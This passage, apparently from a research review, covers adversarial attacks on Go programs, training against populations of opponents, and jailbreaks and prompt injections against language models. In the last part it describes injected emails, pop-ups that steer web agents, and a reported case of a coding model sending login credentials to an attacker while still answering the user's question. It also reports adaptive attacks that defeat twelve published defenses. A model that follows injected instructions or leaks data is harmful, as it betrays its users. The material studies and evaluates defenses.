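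They also trained two adversaries against defender 9 without using any of the intermediate defenders. When defender 9 searched 512 positions per move, the adversary that started from the early version of the original adversary won 81% of games, and the one that started from the finished original won 91%. Both won with new forms of the circular attack, which defender 9 had already seen in nine other forms.

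### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighboring points on the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is slightly better than the best human players when it searches 65,536 positions per move. At that setting, it lost 78% of games to a version of the original adversary that had trained against it. At 512 positions, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer.

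Adapting the original adversary to attack the transformer took 409 GPU-days, a large amount compared with the 563 used to train the transformer. The attack is good evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness, though only weak evidence about how little compute someone would need to exploit a transformer.

A test on an 11-by-11 board shows that a circular group triggers the mistake. Tseng and colleagues built a position in which Black is winning but White has such a group. The transformer, searching 512 positions, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. When it searched 2,048 positions, it judged the original position correctly.

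A transformer with many more layers might still do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite a concurrent study of a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network played better and handled circular positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it remained vulnerable.

### What the defenses achieved

The defenses did weaken some attacks. The table gives each adversary's win rate, where Tseng and colleagues report it, by the number of positions the defender searched per move. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defender.

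| Defender | Adversary | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defense) | Original | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular variant | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large loop | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Defender 9 | Attacker 9 | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Defender 9 | New, from early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
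| Defender 9 | New, from original | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

At 4,096 positions, no attack on a defended program matched the original adversary's 97%. The two new attacks on defender 9 almost stopped working at that setting, and the gift attack also became much weaker with more search. An agent with time to think longer therefore gets some real protection from these attacks. KataGo's December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 positions per move, so even the column for 512 describes very strong play. Longer search would help less on a road, where a driver may have only a fraction of a second to respond.

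More search protected the agent much less against the strongest attacks. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues used a copy of each defender limited to 512 positions per move. As a defender searched more, its results improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against this weaker copy, although those adversaries are much worse at ordinary Go.

It's hard to predict which attacks will weaken as opponents search more. Except for the original, all the adversaries in the table trained against opponents that searched at most 1,024 positions per move. Some still won when opponents searched 65,536 positions, but others failed at 4,096. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. Another adversary that seems to have stalled might also find one with more training.

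Whether the defenses increased the compute needed for an attack depends on what the attacker already has. Attacker 9 took over three times as much compute as the original adversary, counting all the training that went into it. But an attacker who starts with a published adversary can skip its earlier training. Leaving that training out, the large-loop attack took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

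Defending against a known attack appears to take less compute than finding a new one. Across the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. This is why Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. But the developer has to spend the compute to find those attacks, or wait for someone else to use them.

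People can carry out several of these attacks without a computer's help, as they could with the original. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, used the large-loop attack to beat the December 2023 network on the third attempt, when the network was searching 4,096 positions per move. The other circular variant took more than 20 attempts at 512 positions per move, and the gift attack worked only when the network barely searched. Pelrine also beat the transformer when it searched 65,536 positions per move.

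None of the defended programs is human-robust. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could escape the circular attacks almost every time, by capturing the adversary's stones inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop.

### Why the weakness persists

One explanation, already raised for the original attack, is that self-play produces too narrow a range of positions. Several separately developed programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, have the same weakness, as we would expect if a shared training method were responsible. The transformer result also supports this explanation, because it rules out the most obvious alternative, that convolutional networks cause the weakness.

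A game the transformer lost to a professional, Ryan Li, provides further evidence. Li played the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence, and the program went wrong early. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until developers added positions from the sequence to its training by hand. The transformer's training didn't include those positions, and self-play alone left it with the same weakness. In this case, at least, the weakness seems to come mostly from a lack of practice.

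Another explanation is that **the networks generalize poorly from examples**. Defender 9 had trained on thousands of circular positions but still failed on new ones that look much the same to people. The same attack also worked on KataGo's December 2023 network, which had learned from a different set of circular positions. Attacker 9 won 36% of games against that network at 4,096 positions per move, despite never having trained against it.

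In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives an example of how this might happen. A group of stones normally survives if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't safely fill. A common rule of thumb treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for most groups but can be wrong for a group that forms a loop, whose apparently false eyes may keep it alive. Wu says people usually understand this once someone explains it, whereas a network needs many examples of each kind of case. There are many kinds, because the outcome can depend on the size of the loop, the eyes, and how many groups are fighting at once.

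These explanations are compatible. I think narrow self-play explains why the programs had the weakness to begin with, but we need poor generalization to explain why it survived so many added examples. If poor generalization is the harder problem, adding known attacks to training will keep fixing the cases a developer has found while leaving similar ones open. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that might help, including more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, training against a wider range of strategies, and updating the agent while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

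### Go programs since 2024

In the interview, Wu says that thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considers the underlying research problem unsolved and expects some rare combinations to fool the network.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight major titles, said on a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones. The report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), doesn't include the program version or any game records, so he may have been describing wins against older networks.

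A person can also beat a Go program through ordinary good play with a handicap, without using an exploit. In July 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo started with a two-stone advantage and beat KataGo by four and a half points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and Shin won by choosing an opening that used up much of the board and then protecting his early lead.

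KataGo also adopted a transformer design in summer 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis and misread fewer complicated fights. Better ordinary play may not make them harder to exploit, since the earlier transformer played at a professional level but lost most of its games against an adversary. To find out, someone would have to train a new adversary against them.

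## Diversity of training opponents

In the nine rounds of Go training, the defender met one new attacker at a time and usually lost to the next. A developer could instead train the agent against many opponents at once. The benefit should depend on how much the opponents differ as well as on how many there are. For example, a driving agent might learn a lot more from three drivers who use different tricks than from fifty who all pretend to yield in the same way, since the fifty would teach it little more than one of them would.

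### Overfitting to one opponent

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. A more random adversary hardly helps, because a typical neural-network policy randomizes each action separately. The adversary can produce gusts from both sides, which cancel out on average, but it can't choose a side at random once and then keep blowing from that side. The robot therefore never learns to handle a steady wind that could come from either side.

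They address this by training several adversaries alongside the agent and drawing one at random for each episode. For example, once a robot has learned to resist wind from the north, another adversary can gain an advantage by applying wind from the south.

They tested this on simulated robots, with adversaries that could add a small disturbance to each of the robot's actions. They then swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but far worse against those from other runs, while agents trained with three still did well. The swapped adversaries had never trained against the agents they faced, so this test is easier than one where a new adversary trains against the agent.

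They also changed the friction on parts of the robots. The table gives the average reward in those tests.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The one-legged Hopper gained most. For Ant, five adversaries were no better than one.

Agents can overfit to each other even when neither is deliberately searching for the other's weaknesses. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. When they paired agents from training runs that differed only in random seed, the players' combined score fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. The score barely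 fell in two other games where the players had little need to coordinate.

### Car-following against new adversaries

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, come closest to testing whether a varied set of opponents protects a safety behavior. They tried to repair the imitation learner that their lead-car adversaries had exploited the year before. The lead car could drive at 12 to 30 m/s, the range in which the learner had crashed most.

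The follower trained for 2,500 five-minute episodes against 1 to 50 adversarial lead cars, each in its own simulation. The lead cars kept learning as the follower improved. In two comparison versions, the follower faced a single adversary that had stopped learning. Kuutti and colleagues then trained five new adversaries against each finished follower, for 2,500 episodes each.

Training only against adversaries could make the follower forget how to drive in ordinary traffic, so they added a second loss. The follower's action is a single number between −1 and 1, with braking below zero and acceleration above it. If $a$ is its action and $a_0$ is what the original policy would have done in the same situation, the follower minimizes

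$$-L_{\text{adv}} + \kappa\,|a - a_0|.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss the adversary tries to reduce, so the first term rewards the follower for thwarting the adversary. The second term penalizes any departure from the original policy, with weight $\kappa$. The original policy already drove well in ordinary traffic, so the follower has little reason to depart from it there, but braking earlier can be worth the penalty when an adversary sets a trap.

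The table gives average collisions per new adversary, the average number of episodes before the first collision, and the average headway in ordinary driving.

| Training | Collisions in 2,500 episodes | Episodes before first collision | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 800 | 245 | 2.0 |
| Fixed adversary, no added loss | 0 | – | 21.1 |
| Fixed adversary, added loss | 2,490 | 3 | 3.3 |
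| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 538 | 2.0 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 532 | 2.0 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 1,146 | 2.0 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 775 | 2.0 |

The follower with no collisions stayed an average of 585 m behind the car in front, which is like avoiding collisions at a junction by waiting there forever. With the added loss it drove closer, but it overfitted to the one adversary it was trained against. It crashed in almost every episode with new adversaries, and 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original policy never crashed. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) explains that fixed adversaries are poor for training because, as the agent improves, its remaining failures move to situations that those adversaries rarely produce.

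Even when the single adversary could learn, the follower ended up with more collisions than the original policy. Training against 25 adversaries cut collisions by 90.25%, from 800 to 78, with no loss in ordinary driving. This is good evidence that training against several learning opponents can protect against new ones.

With 50 adversaries, collisions rose again to 320. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that the adversaries had too little practice, because the total number of episodes stayed at 2,500, which left about 50 for each adversary instead of 100. Each result also seems to come from a single trained follower, so luck may explain part of the difference.

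The best follower was still exploitable, crashing in about 3% of episodes overall and in roughly 6% of episodes after a new adversary's first success. Under the same speed limits, the car that Kuutti and colleagues had earlier trained by reinforcement learning, without adversarial training, never crashed. The basic training method seems to have mattered more here than the adversaries.

The five new adversaries also had the same reward and learning method as the ones in training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that attack settings that work against one defense often fail against others, so it tests each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Testing against five attackers with one group of settings could easily miss a weakness.

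The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of adversaries from that of their variety. Kuutti and colleagues didn't measure how much the adversaries' tactics differed. They pre-trained only five, so the larger groups may have started with duplicates.

### The price of a larger population

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent a full course of training. Their version of population-based reinforcement learning has one main agent and $n$ opponents. It alternates between two steps:

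1. The opponents train against a frozen copy of the agent.
2. The agent trains against frozen copies of all the opponents.

Each opponent trains for as many timesteps as the agent, so the total is $n+1$ times the agent's own training.

They first tested ordinary self-play agents in a zero-sum version of Laser Tag. The agents had trained for 25 million timesteps, but a new adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them. Some agents were much harder to exploit than others, though they differed only in their random seed.

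Czempin and Gleave then trained agents with 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally made the agents harder to exploit, although the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. An adversary needed almost twice as much training to beat the agent trained with 80 opponents as it did to beat one trained by self-play.

This defense requires a lot of training. An agent and 80 opponents train for a combined 2.025 billion timesteps, whereas adversaries came out ahead on average within 50 million, at most 2.5% as many. Training against the population made the agent harder to exploit in absolute terms, but it increased the defender's training much more than the attacker's. Czempin and Gleave think the extra computation is often tolerable, because a developer may have far more computing power than most attackers and can limit how often outsiders query the agent.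 Neither advantage helps much if the attacker has a copy of the agent.

Longer attacks also complicate the comparison, because self-play agents looked more robust by the end. The adversaries' average score against them fell after 20 million timesteps, while the average score against population-trained agents eventually rose above zero. The drop was probably due to unstable adversary training, and an attacker would keep the best version it had found, so this is weak evidence that the self-play agents were safe.

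In their other game, Simple Push, a small population was enough. The defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements, so the defender can move in ways that mislead the aggressor. But the attack only worked after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending any of 50 signals. The signals had no other effect on the game, so an ideal player would ignore them.

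With this channel, an adversary playing as the defender scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as an ordinary opponent did. Training the aggressor with two opponents removed this advantage for adversaries that trained no longer than the aggressor had. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no significant further improvement. Adversaries given twice as much training gained only a small edge.

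Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag leaves room for more. If they are right, the population of training opponents a developer needs depends on how many kinds of sensible strategy the game allows, which can be few even in a game with a huge number of states. Driving probably allows many strategies, since a hostile driver can vary speed, timing and position, and use other cars.

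Vinitsky and colleagues found diminishing returns with far fewer opponents. They tried up to 11 adversaries on Hopper, and robustness peaked at about three. As in the car-following experiment, they held total training constant, so each extra adversary left less practice for the others. But gains also shrank in Laser Tag, where every opponent trained fully, so a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Gains may also shrink because later opponents mostly repeat what earlier ones do.

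### Different seeds, similar strategies

Czempin and Gleave's opponents shared the same network design and goal, and differed only in their random seed. Vinitsky and colleagues also relied on chance to make their adversaries different. A seed changes the network's starting weights and the random choices it makes while learning, but not what earns reward. If one weakness is much easier to find than the rest, most seeds will probably produce opponents that exploit it.

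We can see the problem in the objective that Vinitsky and colleagues use. With $n$ adversaries, it amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{\mu_i} J_R(\pi,\mu_i).$$

If every adversary found its exact best response, all $n$ terms would be equal and the sum would reduce to the single-adversary objective. Extra adversaries help only because learning is imperfect, so some get stuck on different weaknesses or move to new ones at different times. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help, and they expect the adversaries to end up identical when there is only one way to make the agent fail.

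A larger population makes it more likely that some opponent discovers the feint, but on average doesn't make the feint more common in training. At the junction, suppose each opponent has a 5% chance of discovering the feint during training and otherwise learns ordinary driving. The chance that at least one discovers it is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 23% for 5 opponents and 98% for 80. But only about four of the 80 would feint. If the agent meets all 80 equally often, about 5% of its meetings are feints, well below the 11.4% at which it would go over budget, so training doesn't correct the weakness.

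The evidence on seeds is mixed. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that agents in larger populations behaved more differently from one another, without being rewarded for it. But it measures how much their actions vary, and two agents can differ in most of their actions while relying on the same trick. In Go, the two new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the last defender started from different networks, yet both developed circular attacks.

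Opponents rewarded directly for being different can look different by playing badly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes a method that avoids this self-sabotage and reports that the resulting agents cope better with unfamiliar partners. A developer can also vary who trains against whom, and *Pick Your Battles* (2021) finds that some arrangements consistently produce stronger and more diverse populations. With language models, *GPT-Red* reports that an attacker produces more varied attacks when it trains against several defenders.

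### Adding opponents that beat the current mix

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, build variety into the choice of new opponents. Each side keeps a population of policies, and the method repeats three steps:

1. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each side, such as an equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies.
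3. Train a new policy for each side as an approximate best response to the other side's mixture, and add it to the population.

If the mixtures are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no player can gain by switching to another policy already in the population. A new policy that does gain must therefore behave differently from all of those policies. Changing only the random seed doesn't guarantee such a difference.

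*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small game that illustrates the steps and a weakness in them. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A. The best response is B, which wins 1 point, so A has an exploitability of 1. Both players then add B, and the equilibrium of the game restricted to A and B is to play B every time. But C beats B by 2 points, so exploitability rises to 2. Both players add C in the next round, and the new equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.

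A developer who ran out of computing power after the first round would deploy something worse than the starting policy. McAleer and colleagues avoid this by choosing the mixture with the best worst-case result against all opponents, including those outside the population. In this example, that mixture plays A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and its exploitability is 2/3. In large games they can only approximate this choice, by training an opponent while they adjust the mixture. The approximation doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, but it rarely did in their experiments.

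If PSRO computes best responses and equilibria exactly, it reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, though it may have to add every strategy to its population first. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this happens even in rock-paper-scissors. In larger games, the best responses are approximate, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes that a limited training budget fills the population with under-trained policies.

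Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, parallel version of PSRO in Laser Tag, where it reduced the loss caused by an unfamiliar partner from 34–72% to 5.5–15%. In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version did better than Heinrich and Silver's method against a set of fixed players but ended up more exploitable, so doing well against varied opponents doesn't prove that a method will do well against a worst-case opponent.

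### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave some opponents the specific job of finding weaknesses. Their system, AlphaStar, plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained in a league with three types of agent:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone, and they are the ones that the developers deploy.
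- **Main exploiters** train against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat the whole league.

DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practice by exposing flaws, and who don't try to beat every opponent. An exploiter can therefore specialize in a trick that would be useless against other opponents.

The league regularly saves frozen copies of all these agents as future opponents. In half of its games, a main agent plays one of these copies, chosen with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating that copy and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent the agent beats 50% of the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues explain that if opponents were chosen uniformly, the agent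 could ignore exploits that are strong but rare.

The same idea would help with the rare feint. Suppose the developer weights each of the 80 opponents at the junction by the agent's collision probability against it, which is 0.40 for those that feint and averages 0.005 for the rest. The four that feint then make up

$$\frac{4 \times 0.40}{4 \times 0.40 + 76 \times 0.005} \approx 81\%$$

of the meetings, up from 5%. The agent would be far over budget and would have to change. Weighting by win rate might not have this effect, since an opponent can cause collisions without winning.

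Weighting works only if some opponent has found the exploit. In StarCraft, a player who has learned to use ground units does worse at first after switching to aircraft, and is very unlikely to find the long sequence of moves that makes them effective. The feint similarly works only when a driver gets several things right. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from a policy that imitated human players, and regularly reset the exploiters to that policy, because human games supplied variety that random exploration would probably have missed.

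AlphaStar's full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. In a smaller experiment, main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches, played under anonymous accounts, don't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. The main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon counter-strategies.

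Including exploiters in a league doesn't guarantee variety either. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league modeled on AlphaStar's, with one main agent and four exploiters. The agent kept improving, but the range of strategies in the league was very limited. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters found weaknesses much better when trained towards specified goals.

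League training helped protect agents against new exploiters in one other game but made little difference in a second. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies groups of six agents sharing a resource that a free-rider tries to take. Exploitability scores were 1.20 to 1.51 after training against a growing pool of learned exploiters, 1.90 to 2.24 after training against one fixed adversary, and 6 with no protection. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning*, a new exploiter succeeded about 94% of the time against league-trained policies on either side, compared with 96% and 91% against independently trained policies.

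## Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

When the agent is a language model, the opponent writes text, so it has far more options than an opponent that moves a car or places stones. The constraint is to refuse harmful requests, or to ignore instructions planted in the material the model reads. If each violation has a cost of 1, the attack success rate estimates the model's expected cost against a given attacker.

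A fixed opponent is usually a list of prompts written before the defense existed. Such a list is weaker than the fixed drivers in earlier experiments because it can't react to the agent from moment to moment, as they did. An adaptive attacker learns how the defense works, tries prompts on it and revises the ones that fail. Anyone can copy a prompt that works, so a low average success rate on an old list is poor evidence about the worst-case harm.

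### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a **jailbreak**, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a **prompt injection**, an outsider tries to make the model act against its user. For example, a model sorting someone's email might open a message with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

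OpenAI's *GPT-Red* uses "prompt injection" more broadly. It classes the email case as an indirect prompt injection. A direct one comes from a user who tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to extract a secret PIN. Results for the two need to be reported separately because recent models resist direct injections much better than indirect ones.

An injection can succeed without disrupting the user's task. In one example from *GPT-Red*, the model GPT-5.3-codex ran a command to send a file of login credentials to an attacker, then correctly answered the user's question about Apple's accounts. An operator who checked only the answer would have missed the attack, just as one who watches only a robot's reward can miss its safety violations.

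### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work. Some attacks used reinforcement learning or the model's gradients, some used an automated search in which another language model rewrote failed attempts, and some were written by people.

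| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known kinds of jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known kinds of injection | 100% |
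| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known kinds of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure, which was the model's accuracy on a task other than the one its user had set. Under attack, the model did that other task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. The tests differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defenses.

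The contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The success rate of fixed attacks against these defenses was as low as 1% in AgentDojo, which tests models that use tools for office work and travel. Against MetaSecAlign, it was 2% on the same kind of test.

Results also depended on the underlying model. The next table gives some of the AgentDojo results. The search could query the defended model up to 800 times per test case. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, counting only the cases where the search succeeded.

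| Model | Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack without any added defense. A developer who added a useless defense and ran the fixed test would still measure a 0% attack success rate, and might credit the defense. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting cut the success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, a benefit the fixed test could not have detected.

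Some filters made the model much less useful and still failed to stop most attacks. With the Protect AI filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%, and the search succeeded in 90% of cases. PIGuard lowered the score by the same amount but reduced the search's success rate to 71%.

The MELON defense relied partly on secrecy. With one model, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, and one who knew how it worked succeeded in 95%. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual practice in security research of assuming that the attacker knows the defense's design.

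They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, to find out whether each defense could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A defense that fails this test might still stop a casual attacker. But successful searches on AgentDojo typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, which is little effort.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with prize money and more than 500 participants. They compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

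This comparison favors the human attackers, because many people tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People were still useful as testers, because together they found attacks that the search missed.

Most of the participants' submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked with MELON. That is a big improvement if an attacker gets only one try, but not if hundreds of people can keep trying and share what works. In another scenario, Spotlighting seemed to make the model more vulnerable, as the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants didn't know which models had a defense.

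### Unfamiliar attacks and adaptive ones

A defense can fail because an attack is unfamiliar, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defense. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of failure from failures caused by attackers adapting to the defense. They built web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each pop-up had a button that led to an attacker's page or download, but nothing visible indicated this.

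They tested 11 defenses on an agent that read both screenshots and page elements. With no defense, the fixed pages succeeded in 89.3% of runs. With a defense, they still succeeded in about 81% on average, although several of the defenses had almost completely stopped older pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly. The attacker then got up to 10 rounds to revise each page using feedback from the defense, which raised the average to 92%. The defenses therefore failed mostly because the pages were unfamiliar, before the attacker adapted.

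Adaptation raised the attack success rate most against SnapGuard, the defense that did best on the fixed pages. SnapGuard inspects screenshots, and the fixed pages succeeded against it in only 15.9% of runs. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the image's visual complexity, which was triggered by the uniform borders in the test screenshots. After the attacker revised the pages, the success rate rose to 80.6%. A developer choosing a defense by its score on the fixed pages would have picked SnapGuard, and much of its advantage would have disappeared within 10 rounds.

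Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate on the original fixed pages fell from 87.0% to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The detector seems to have learned to distrust pop-ups in general. Because the test used a known attack, it does not measure how well the retrained detector resists an attacker who adapts to it.

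All these tests used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and larger models might be harder to fool. But the successful pages also worked on two other models without further changes.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training has produced real robustness only when it searched for new attacks as the model improved. Even then, the model was robust only to the kinds of attack included in the search.

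*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, the defender replies, and a separate model judges the result. The attacker wins by getting a harmful reply or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't win simply by refusing everything.

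They compared this with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The first four rows show attack success rates on sets of adversarial prompts, and the last row shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of GPT-4o. In the last two columns, training also included practice on ordinary conversations.

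| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks, with practice | Self-play, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Preferred to GPT-4o | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

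Self-play did better than fixed attacks on all four sets, but both methods made the model worse at conversation. Practice restored the quality of its answers but undid part of the safety gain. Self-play also lost its advantage on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

These tests all use fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks, but compared the self-play model only with the original one. The success rate of the strongest attack, which plans over several turns of conversation, fell from 76% to 66%, and from 88% to 80% for a smaller model in the same family. Self-play therefore helped against adaptive attackers, but these results don't show whether it helped more than training on fixed attacks would have.

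Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, so the players wouldn't be at equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on the judge, since a reply counts as safe if the judge labels it safe. The game used in training also differs from the one the guarantee covers, because refusing a harmless request loses points instead of scoring zero. Liu and colleagues accept that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice, and the 66% suggests that their defender is far from one.

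### Attackers that settle on one trick

An attacker that learns can still produce attacks with little variety. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when the two learned together through self-play. The researchers attribute part of this variety to letting the attacker reason privately before it writes, since self-play without that step produced the least varied attacks.

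Training attackers and defenders together doesn't always keep one side from dominating. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders, switching between them every 10 steps. They first trained the attacker alone. Without this, the defender quickly dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding good ones.

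The table gives attack success rates for defenders that all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. AdvGame is another method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
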